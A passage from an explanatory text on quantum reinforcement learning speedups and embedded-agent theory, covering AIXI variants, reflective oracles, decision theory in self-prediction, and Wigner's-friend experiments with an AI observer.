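for a random $x$. It applies a Hadamard gate to every bit and measures. The amplitudes cancel for every string that has an odd number of 1s in common with $s$. If $s$ is 110, only 000, 001, 110 and 111 can appear. From 001 the agent learns that the last bit of $s$ is 0, and from 110 that the first two bits are equal. As $s$ is not 000, it must be 110. In general, a number of episodes proportional to $n$ is enough.

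An agent could solve this task by repeating one fixed sequence forever. To prevent that, Dunjko, Liu and colleagues add an action that moves the agent to a random point in the first half of the winning path. The best policy then depends on the current state, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. They prove that a classical agent still needs at least $2^{n/4}$ interactions, up to a polynomial factor, while a quantum agent needs about $n^2$. For $n=200$, ignoring constants and that factor, the classical agent needs at least $10^{15}$ interactions and the quantum agent about 40,000.

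An exponential gap between quantum and classical agents is possible in reinforcement learning, but the proof relies on the rigid structure of $f$. For unstructured search, Grover's quadratic speedup is the best possible.

### A photonic chip and a changing maze

Saggio, Asenbeck and colleagues (2021), in *Experimental quantum speed-up in reinforcement learning agents*, tested a hybrid agent on a photonic chip. Some parts of the chip acted as the agent and others as the environment. A single photon travelled along four possible paths, which represented two qubits. One qubit represented the action sequence, which was either rewarded or not, and the other represented the reward.

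The agent started with a 1 percent chance of choosing a rewarded sequence. One round of Grover's algorithm raises this to about 8.8 percent but takes two episodes, a quantum one and then a classical one to collect the reward, so the gain per episode is about 4.4-fold. The gain disappears when the agent's chance of success without Grover's algorithm reaches 39.6 percent, which is when the agent switched to classical play.

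Averaged over 165 agents, the hybrid strategy took 100 episodes to reach a 37 percent chance of winning, 63 percent fewer than the 270 the classical strategy took. Theory predicted 97 and 293, respectively. Saggio and colleagues counted the hybrid strategy's classical test episodes in the learning time but did not run them, because the circuit was accurate enough to do without them. The experiment confirms that the mechanism works in hardware, but it does not test a search through many sequences, because one qubit represented them all.

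A fast learner may be at a disadvantage when the task changes, because its policy favours the old solution more strongly. Sefrin, Radons and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Quantum reinforcement learning in dynamic environments*, using a numerical simulation of a maze with a moving target. They added a forgetting mechanism that gradually moves the agent's policy back towards random choice.

With a fixed route for the target, the hybrid agent found its first reward after 17.9 episodes on average, compared with 58.4 for the classical agent. In another maze, the target switched to a new route once the agent had won four of its last five tries. This was a hard test for the hybrid agent because no action sequence won on both routes. At one forgetting rate, the hybrid agent needed 62.8 episodes after the switch to win four of five again, and the classical agent needed 121.5. For roughly the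 first 60 of those episodes, however, the hybrid agent was less likely to win than the classical agent, and at first only about a tenth as likely. When each agent used its best forgetting rate, the hybrid agent needed 112.7 episodes in total for both routes, and the classical agent needed 187.2.

### Measuring two copies together

Quantum memory can save interactions even if the agent never submits actions in superposition. Hsin-Yuan Huang and colleagues demonstrated this in 2022 with a task in which a source supplies copies of an unknown state of $n$ qubits. There are $4^n-1$ ways to measure X, Y or Z on some or all of the qubits and multiply the results. One of these measurements has an average result of 0.9, and all the others average 0. After the source has stopped, the agent must say whether a particular measurement is the one that averages 0.9.

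An agent that measures each copy separately can cover at most $2^n-1$ compatible products at a time, so it needs at least $2^n+1$ settings to cover them all, or about a million for 20 qubits. An agent with a quantum memory can store one copy until the next arrives and measure both together. X, Y and Z are incompatible on one qubit, but XX, YY and ZZ are compatible on two, as in the last column of the Peres–Mermin square. One joint measurement therefore gives the product of the two copies' results for each of the $4^n-1$ measurements. This product averages $0.9^2=0.81$ for the special measurement and 0 for the rest, so a few dozen pairs are enough to answer the question.

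Huang and colleagues proved that the number of copies needed grows exponentially with $n$ without a quantum memory but stays constant with one. They demonstrated the advantage with up to 40 superconducting qubits and 1,300 gates. Perrier attributes this advantage to nonlocal correlations, but the two copies need not be entangled with each other. The agent gains by keeping the first copy unmeasured until the second arrives.

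### What happens if the environment records every action

Quantum search over action sequences stops working if the environment keeps a record of each action, because the amplitudes can no longer cancel. In the example with 1,024 sequences, the agent is no more likely to pick the winning sequence after 25 rounds (50 episodes) than at the start.

Recording the agent's actions would eliminate the quadratic and exponential speed-ups, the gain on the photonic chip and the faster learning in the changing maze. The advantage in Huang and colleagues' task would remain if the agent's requests were recorded, since asking for another copy is an ordinary classical action, but it would disappear if something measured the qubits before they reached the agent. Faster simulation and faster counting of programs take place inside the agent, so recording its actions doesn't affect them.

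Most environments keep such records. Dunjko, Liu and colleagues write that the classical, macroscopic environments of ordinary reinforcement learning effectively rule out their method, and *Machine learning & artificial intelligence in the quantum domain* (2017) calls the required control over the environment "quite restrictive" in practice. They see more promise in quantum laboratories, where the environment already consists of quantum systems, and in games that the agent simulates on its own quantum computer, much as game-playing programs train against themselves. In the simulated games, the agent saves computing time rather than interactions with the outside world.

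## What happens when the agent is part of the world?

A real agent is embedded, meaning that it runs on hardware inside the world it models and acts on, so events in that world can damage it or change its program. AIXI's formula leaves this out because it assumes that the agent computes outside the world, an assumption called dualism.

Suppose lever 1 pays nothing and lever 2 pays one coin per pull. Lever 3 pays two coins once, but also rewrites the agent's program so that it pulls lever 1 from then on. With ten cycles left, an AIXI that expects the levers to keep paying as before values lever 3 at $2+9=11$ coins, because it plans to pull lever 2 in the remaining nine cycles. Pulling lever 2 in all ten cycles would earn 10 coins, so AIXI pulls lever 3 and ends up with 2. The formula maximises over later actions, which assumes that AIXI will still be choosing them.

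### Why AIXI is missing from its own hypotheses

AIXI's choices are harder to compute than any environment in its class, so a world that contains an AIXI agent is not in the class. The convergence theorem requires the true environment to be in the class, so it does not apply to such a world. It does not apply even when two AIXI agents play rock-paper-scissors, because each is part of the other's environment.

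Adding AIXI to the class does not solve the problem, because the larger class has a different mixture, and the best policy for that mixture is a new agent, which may be missing from the larger class too. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes this regress for two players who keep adding each other's policies to their hypotheses. A solution needs a class that already contains the optimal agents defined over it.

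### Joint AIXI and the echo environment

Wyeth and Hutter study the most direct way to put the agent back into the world. Their "joint AIXI" applies Solomonoff's prior to the whole string of actions and percepts, so that one program has to explain both. If $\xi_J$ is this prior, the forecast for a percept is

$$\xi_J(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)=\frac{\xi_J(h_{<t}a_te_t)}{\xi_J(h_{<t}a_t)}.$$

The agent then plans with expectimax as before.

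Joint AIXI's hypotheses predict the agent's actions as well as its percepts, so an action changes their weights before the next percept arrives. In AIXI, the weights don't change until the percept arrives. Suppose a machine has two levers and there are two equally likely hypotheses. In one, the machine always pays and the agent pulls lever 1 with probability 0.9. In the other, the machine never pays and the agent pulls lever 1 with probability 0.1. Pulling lever 1 raises the weight of the first hypothesis to 0.9, so joint AIXI expects a payout with probability 0.9 from lever 1 and 0.1 from lever 2. AIXI would expect a payout with probability 0.5 from either lever, because the choice of lever doesn't affect whether the machine pays. Joint AIXI thus follows evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news, whereas causal decision theory counts only what the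 action brings about.

Wyeth and Hutter test whether joint AIXI can learn in an environment where the agent sends a 0 or a 1 and gets the same bit back as its reward. A person would notice the pattern after a few cycles. But a 2011 theorem by Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane implies that, for some infinite sequence of actions, the probability joint AIXI assigns to the correct bit does not converge to 1.

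The probability that joint AIXI gives to the whole series of echoes therefore shrinks to zero as the series grows. If the correct echo has a probability of at most 0.9 in each of a hundred cycles, the probability of all hundred is below 0.00003. AIXI's mixture, by contrast, always gives the series at least $2^{-K}$, where $K$ is the complexity of the echo environment. Joint AIXI therefore lacks the dominance property on which AIXI's error bound depends.

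Such a series of actions cannot be computable, so an adversary who wants joint AIXI to fail must use an uncomputable rule. If the series were computable, a program could print all the actions with their echoes, and dominance over that program would make the forecasts converge.

### What normalisation repairs

Joint AIXI's forecasts may sum to less than one, because some programs stop. Dividing by the sum gives a normalised forecast:

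$$\hat\xi_J(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)=\frac{\xi_J(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)}{\sum_{e}\xi_J(e\mid h_{<t}a_t)}.$$

Wyeth and Hutter show that this forecast converges to the correct percept in every deterministic environment of the class, even if an adversary chooses the actions.

In the echo environment, the unnormalised forecast goes wrong because its probabilities sum to less than one, and the missing part belongs to programs that stop. Joint AIXI is not expecting the wrong bit, since the normalised probability of a wrong echo tends to zero. If the correct echo has probability 0.7 and the wrong one 0.001, for instance, normalising raises the correct one to 0.9986. Without normalisation, joint AIXI would keep planning as though there were a 30 percent chance of no further reward.

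The repaired guarantee is weaker than AIXI's. It sets no limit on the total error and covers only deterministic environments. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that it extends to random ones, but the question is still open.

They also do not know whether joint AIXI fails when it chooses its own actions. No program in its class generates those actions, so the usual convergence proof does not apply. But its policy may never produce the adversary's series, so although the theorem rules out a general guarantee, it does not show that the agent would fail to learn the echo.

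Another mixture in the same paper does keep AIXI's guarantee. It extracts an environment from each joint hypothesis and updates the weights on percepts alone. This mixture dominates both AIXI's $\xi$ and the joint forecast, so its total error is bounded for any series of actions. But because it doesn't update on actions, an agent using it cannot treat its own behaviour as evidence about the world.

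### Reflective oracles

Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proposed reflective oracles in 2015 to stop the regress. Given a program, an input and a number $p$, such an oracle must answer yes if the program outputs 1 with a probability above $p$, and no if the probability is below $p$. If the probability equals $p$, the oracle may answer at random. The program may itself consult the same oracle.

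Letting the oracle answer randomly prevents a paradox. Consider a program that asks the oracle whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above ½, then outputs 1 if the answer is no and 0 if the answer is yes. Any fixed answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers with a fair coin toss, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly ½, and the oracle is allowed to answer randomly in that case.

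With such an oracle, an agent can find a probability to within 1/1000 by asking ten questions, each of which halves the remaining interval. It can also choose between two actions with values $V_1$ and $V_2$ between 0 and 1 by asking, with $p=\tfrac12$, about a program that outputs 1 with probability $\tfrac12+\tfrac12(V_1-V_2)$. The answer identifies the better action and is random only if both are equally good. Ties are one reason AIXI is so hard to compute, but they cause no difficulty here.

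Reflective AIXI considers all environments that a program with access to the oracle can generate. The agent is such a program, so these environments include worlds that contain it or other agents like it. In 2016 Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein proved that at least one reflective oracle is limit computable, so an ordinary program can approximate its answers with guesses that eventually settle. Wyeth and Hutter point out that this gives reflective AIXI an approximation algorithm with a better guarantee than anyone has shown for exact AIXI.

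Reflective oracles solve the prediction problem, but not every problem of embedded agency. Reflective AIXI still keeps its policy separate from the environment and maximises over its later actions, so it would make the same mistake with lever 3. It also has unlimited computing power, so the theory does not explain how an agent should value a faster program or a larger memory.

### Uncertainty about one's own policy

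Self-AIXI, which predicts its future actions with a mixture over policies, can represent what lever 3 does. One of its policies might be "pull lever 2, but once lever 3 has been pulled, pull lever 1 forever". If it gives that policy enough weight, it correctly values lever 3 at about 2 coins. AIXI could represent the damage only as a world in which lever 2 stops paying. This gives the correct value for lever 3 but wrongly attributes the loss to lever 2 instead of to the change in the agent's actions.

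The proof that Self-AIXI's behaviour approaches AIXI's assumes that Self-AIXI's mixture includes its own policy. Catt and colleagues, who proposed the agent, did not prove this assumption. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* and a parallel paper by Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor supply the missing proof using reflective oracles. The convergence proof also requires that an unusual action does not, on average, lead to situations where the agent's self-prediction is much further from optimal. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* reports that Solomonoff mixtures violate this condition, so the theorem does not apply to the most natural choice of prior.

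Self-AIXI also keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the environment, so what it knows about its own policy does not help it predict a copy of itself in that environment.

### An agent made of bits on the tape

In 2012, Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring went furthest in making the agent part of the world, with "space-time embedded intelligence". In their most extreme version, a single machine computes the universe, and the agent is a collection of bits on that machine's tape. The machine reads and rewrites those bits under the universe's laws, like any others. The designers must choose the agent's initial bits, up to a fixed length, to maximize the expected utility of the universe's later history.

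This removes the separate agent. Lever 3 is an ordinary event that rewrites part of the tape, and limits on time and memory come from the laws of the universe. But the theory leaves almost everything to the designers' prior over universes. It doesn't fix the form of percepts, the policy or the learning rule, because the laws determine what happens to the bits. Wyeth and Hutter say the theory seems to capture all the problems of embeddedness, but they doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is useful.

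### One mixture over whole universes

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, a framework that researchers at Google published in November 2025, lies between these positions. Its hypotheses are "universes", programs that generate the agent's actions as well as its percepts, as in joint AIXI. The agent uses a mixture over universes to predict its own next action and, for each action, the next percept. Unlike in joint AIXI, the hypothesis class includes the agent itself, so the agent's predictions converge along the history that actually happens.

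Because each universe includes the agent, the agent's action can be evidence about other agents. In a prisoner's dilemma, for example, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0. Suppose the agent gives weight 0.8 to universes in which the other player runs the same program and makes the same choice, and 0.2 to universes in which the other player chooses by tossing a coin. The agent's own choice doesn't change these weights.

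If the agent cooperates, the other player cooperates with probability $0.8+0.1=0.9$, so cooperating is worth 2.7. If it defects, the other player cooperates with probability 0.1, so defecting is worth $0.5+0.9=1.4$. The agent therefore cooperates, as it would whenever the first weight is above 3/7. An agent that follows causal decision theory gives the other player's cooperation the same probability $p$ in both cases. Defecting is then worth $1+4p$ and cooperating $3p$, so this agent always defects.

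The framework derives this kind of reasoning from the universal prior. A universe has a shorter program if the agent and its environment share code. In the earlier example, a 300-bit agent and a 400-bit environment share a 200-bit routine, so a prior over universes gives the pair a weight of about $2^{-500}$ instead of $2^{-700}$. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that every universal prior over universes contains such links between agents and environments, and that their strength has no upper limit.

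The agent can use one of two oracles. With a reflective oracle, it can plan without a horizon, and agents with different priors can interact. But the oracle fills in the missing probability of programs that never finish, possibly arbitrarily. The framework's new alternative, the "reflective universal inductor", answers questions about the universal mixture itself and leaves that probability out. With this oracle, however, all agents must share one prior, and each can plan only a fixed number of steps ahead.

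The agent also has trouble evaluating actions it never expects to take. Its forecast of what happens if it pulls lever 2 is undefined if every universe gives that action probability zero. The framework therefore requires every history to have a positive probability, and including one universe with random actions is enough to ensure this. But suppose the agent is almost sure that it lives in a universe where it always pulls lever 1. Pulling lever 2 would rule out that universe, so the forecast for lever 2 comes entirely from other universes, where the lever may work differently. The agent may then avoid a good lever because of how it works in universes the agent considers unlikely.

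### Entanglement between agent and world

In all these theories, someone who knew the exact state of the universe would also know the exact state of the agent. In quantum mechanics this no longer follows. Suppose the agent's memory is one qubit, the environment is another, and their joint state is

$$\frac{|00\rangle+|11\rangle}{\sqrt2}.$$

This is a pure state, meaning that a list of amplitudes describes it completely. The memory alone cannot be described this way. Its density operator is that of a fair coin, so it has one bit of entropy, even though the whole system that contains it has zero.

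The density operator still gives the right probabilities for every measurement on the memory. It omits the memory's correlation with the environment, so it does not predict the results of joint measurements on the two. A theory of an embedded quantum agent would therefore need hypotheses about the joint state of memory and environment, just as the framework above needs hypotheses about whole universes.

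### Can a quantum agent inspect itself?

Perrier and Bennett argue that quantum mechanics threatens an agent's identity. A classical agent can read its memory without changing it, and discarding the record of what it read returns the agent to its earlier state. When a quantum agent measures its memory, it generally changes that memory, and nothing can restore the earlier state. They conclude that a quantum agent cannot confirm its identity by examining itself without also changing what it is.

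The physics is correct for an unknown state. The memory states $(|0\rangle+|1\rangle)/\sqrt2$ and $(|0\rangle-|1\rangle)/\sqrt2$ differ, but measuring either one in the $|0\rangle, |1\rangle$ basis leaves $|0\rangle$ or $|1\rangle$ with equal probability, and no later operation can recover which state was measured. Some measurements have statistics that identify the state completely, so different states give different probabilities for the record. Perrier and Bennett therefore overstate the case when they say that every nontrivial measurement merges different states in this way. Still, no operation can undo such a measurement for every possible state.

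An agent can avoid the problem by choosing how it stores information. If its memory holds only the states $|0\rangle$ and $|1\rangle$, a direct measurement reads them without changing them. It can even check a memory that is in a superposition. Suppose it stores a qubit as

$$\alpha|000\rangle+\beta|111\rangle.$$

If no qubit has flipped, measuring whether neighbouring qubits agree always gives "yes" and leaves $\alpha$ and $\beta$ unchanged. If one qubit has flipped, the answers show which one, and the agent can flip it back. Quantum error correction relies on such measurements, which let a quantum agent check its memory for errors without reading what it contains.

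Perrier and Bennett also question whether a quantum agent can refer to itself or modify its own program, because no-cloning prevents it from copying an unknown quantum program. But a quantum computer's program can be a string of ordinary bits, as it is in QAIXI's definition of complexity. The agent can copy that string, edit it and run the result. No-cloning restricts only knowledge stored as an unknown quantum state.

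Perrier and Bennett have shown that a quantum agent can't recover certain past states. What this means for the agent's identity depends on one's view of identity, but the loss doesn't by itself make it a different agent. A classical agent also changes irreversibly when it overwrites part of its memory, and few people would say that it has become a different agent. AIXI requires a continuing history and a running total of rewards, and both can consist of ordinary bits.

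### Wigner's friend

An embedded quantum agent raises another question, which is whether its percepts are facts for everyone. In 1961 the physicist Eugene Wigner imagined a friend in a sealed laboratory who measures a qubit in the state $(|0\rangle+|1\rangle)/\sqrt2$. The friend sees 0 or 1. Wigner, who stays outside, treats the laboratory as a quantum system and describes it as

$$\frac{|0\rangle|\text{friend saw }0\rangle+|1\rangle|\text{friend saw }1\rangle}{\sqrt2}.$$

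In principle, Wigner could test whether the laboratory is in this state. According to quantum mechanics, the laboratory would pass every time. If it were in one of the two halves of the superposition, with equal chances, it would pass only half the time. So a friend who has seen 0, and who takes the state after the measurement to be $|0\rangle|\text{friend saw }0\rangle$, gives passing a probability of ½, while Wigner gives it a probability of 1.

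An AIXI-like friend could still learn to predict the test. If its record of earlier tests survives, a program that always predicts a pass soon gains weight. But the description that gives Wigner correct predictions does not include the friend's percept as a single fact.

In 2020, Kok-Wei Bong and colleagues showed what one would have to give up to hold that the friend's result is a fact that Wigner's description omits. Their local friendliness theorem concerns friends in sealed laboratories who share entangled particles. A simple version needs only one friend, Charlie, and the CHSH game.

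Charlie receives one qubit of the pair $(|00\rangle+|11\rangle)/\sqrt2$, measures it at an angle of 0°, and gets a result $c$. Bob receives the other qubit far away. Alice stands outside Charlie's laboratory and gets a random question. For question 0, she asks Charlie what he saw and answers $c$. For question 1, she runs the laboratory backwards, which erases Charlie's memory and restores the qubit, then measures it at 45°. Bob measures at 22.5° for question 0 and −22.5° for question 1. As before, Alice and Bob win if their answers agree, except when both questions are 1, when the answers must differ. Quantum mechanics predicts that they win about 85.4 percent of the time.

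The theorem uses these assumptions:

- Absoluteness of observed events: Charlie's result $c$ is a single fact, even in rounds where Alice erases it.
- No superdeterminism: the random questions are independent of earlier events, including $c$.
- Locality: a question on one side does not influence the answer on the other.

Together they limit the success rate to 75 percent. For rounds with a particular value of $c$, let $r_0$ and $r_1$ be the probabilities that Bob's answers to questions 0 and 1 equal $c$, and let $p$ be the probability that Alice's answer to question 1 equals $c$. By the assumptions, none of these probabilities depends on the question the other party is asked.

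| Alice's question | Bob's question | Highest probability of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | $r_0$ |
| 0 | 1 | $r_1$ |
| 1 | 0 | $1-(r_0-p)$ |
| 1 | 1 | $(1-p)+(1-r_1)$ |

In the third row, Bob's answer equals $c$ more often than Alice's does, by $r_0-p$, so their answers must differ at least that often. In the last row, the answers can differ only if at least one of them differs from $c$. The four entries add up to 3, so the average is at most 3/4.

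Bell's theorem gives the same limit for this game, but from stronger assumptions. This argument requires only Charlie's actual result to be a fact, and Alice's answer to question 1 may be random in a way that no local cause explains. Bong and colleagues used two friends and three measurements per side, where their assumptions allow some correlations that Bell's exclude. Quantum mechanics predicts correlations that exceed even this wider limit. Bong and colleagues confirmed the violation with photons, but a photon's path served as each friend, and few people would count a path as an observer.

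### An AI as the friend

In 2023, Howard Wiseman, Eric Cavalcanti and Eleanor Rieffel proposed an experiment in which the friend is an AI with human-level intelligence on a large quantum computer, because no one can reverse the physical processes in a human being. The AI's program consists of reversible gates, so Alice can undo its measurement, along with any thought about the result, by applying the gates in reverse. The experiment would require human-level AI and a quantum computer that can run it without errors.

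They also replaced the assumptions about observed events with assumptions about thoughts. "Ego absolutism" means that my own communicable thoughts are absolutely real, not just real relative to something else. "Friendliness" extends this to the thoughts of any system whose abilities show that it thinks at least as well as I do. "Physical supervenience" ties each thought to a physical process in a limited region, so that the thought has a place and a time. "Local agency" combines the remaining two assumptions into one, that a free choice is uncorrelated with anything outside its future, which is the region a signal from it could reach.

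| Bong and colleagues | Version with an AI friend | Counterpart in AIXI |
|---|---|---|
| Absoluteness of observed events | Ego absolutism, friendliness, physical supervenience | One definite history $h_{<t}$ |
| No superdeterminism | Local agency | Actions enter $\nu$ as free inputs |
| Locality | Local agency | None |

If the friend were an AIXI-like agent, its result $c$ would be a percept in its history, so absoluteness corresponds to AIXI's single definite history. But AIXI needs less than absoluteness, because its formula requires only that the choosing agent have one history, not that this history also be a fact for Alice. The friend could go on maximising expected reward even if $c$ were real only relative to itself.

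This stops working when Alice runs the friend backwards. AIXI's history only grows, but the friend's history loses a percept. If a reward came with that percept, the formula still includes it in the total, although no record remains in the world that the friend received it. AIXI's theory has no rule for whether an erased reward should count.

The theorem leaves open which assumption is false. Bohmian mechanics, which gives particles definite positions, rejects locality. The many-worlds view rejects absoluteness, because Charlie gets both results. Theories in which large systems collapse to a single result could keep all the assumptions, and would predict that the experiment with the AI does not exceed the limit. AIXI doesn't have to choose among these theories, because an AIXI that controls Alice's and Bob's equipment can learn whichever success rate occurs.

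### Reward across branches

According to the many-worlds view, which Hugh Everett proposed in 1957, a measurement has no single result. Each possible result occurs in its own branch of the universe, with a weight equal to its squared amplitude. Perrier leaves open whether QAIXI would then maximise reward across trajectories or across branches. According to arguments by Deutsch and the philosopher David Wallace, both lead to the same action. A result with probability ⅓ becomes a branch with weight ⅓, and the agent still maximises

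$$\sum_k |\alpha_k|^2\,r_k.$$

Deutsch argued in 1999 that a rational agent should use these weights even if it doesn't know the Born rule. Suppose the qubit is in the state $(|0\rangle+|1\rangle)/\sqrt2$. One game pays one coin on result 0 and nothing on result 1, and another pays one coin on result 1 and nothing on result 0. The two games lead to the same payouts with the same amplitudes, so an agent that cares only about payouts should value them equally. Playing both at once earns one coin in every branch, so each is worth half a coin.

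Unequal amplitudes reduce to the equal-amplitude case. Let the qubit be in the state $\sqrt{1/3}\,|0\rangle+\sqrt{2/3}\,|1\rangle$, and let result 1 trigger another measurement with two equally weighted results. This creates three branches of weight ⅓ each. By symmetry, a game that pays three coins only on result 0 is worth one coin. The argument assumes that the extra split does not matter to the agent, since it changes no payout.

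An agent that gave every branch equal weight would violate this assumption. It would value the game at 1.5 coins without the extra measurement and at 1 coin with it. If someone offered it 1.2 coins instead of the game, its choice would depend on an irrelevant event in the apparatus. Wallace, who developed the argument further in *The Emergent Multiverse* (2012), adds that the number of branches has no exact value, because branches separate gradually.

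The main objection is that the agent knows every result will occur, so it has nothing to be uncertain about. The weights then express how much the agent should care about each branch, and it may be rational to care in other proportions. The philosopher Huw Price points out that an agent might care about inequality between its successors. It might prefer one coin in every branch to four coins in a third of them, even though the first option has a lower weighted average.

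Wallace replies that such preferences are inconsistent over time. After the split, each successor cares about its own future and cannot affect the other branches, so it would not carry out a plan that depends on comparing them. He also argues that single-world theories are no better off, because nobody has derived why an agent there should weigh results by their chances. The second reply is more convincing, since the first relies on axioms about consistency over time that a critic like Price can reject. But the second shows only that both views lack a justification for how they weigh results. AIXI does not provide one for either view, because its definition assumes that the agent should maximise expected reward.

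The many-worlds view also changes what AIXI's learning guarantee means. If an agent measures a thousand fresh qubits in the state $(|0\rangle+|1\rangle)/\sqrt2$, there is a branch in which every result is 0, and the agent there will infer the wrong law. The theorem that predictions converge with probability one now means the branches where they fail have zero total weight. An agent can rely on this guarantee only if it already accepts low weight as a reason to disregard a branch.

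A different attitude to branches would change AIXI's behaviour most when the agent can die. Suppose a qubit determines whether lever 2 of the perilous machine pays two coins or ends the interaction. Some people have suggested that a many-worlds agent should ignore the branches in which it does not survive. This has the same effect as rescaling the probabilities of the remaining branches to sum to one, so with the earlier discounting the agent would pull lever 2 forever. AIXI's formula keeps the weight of the branches in which the agent dies and counts their reward as zero, so AIXI pulls lever 1.
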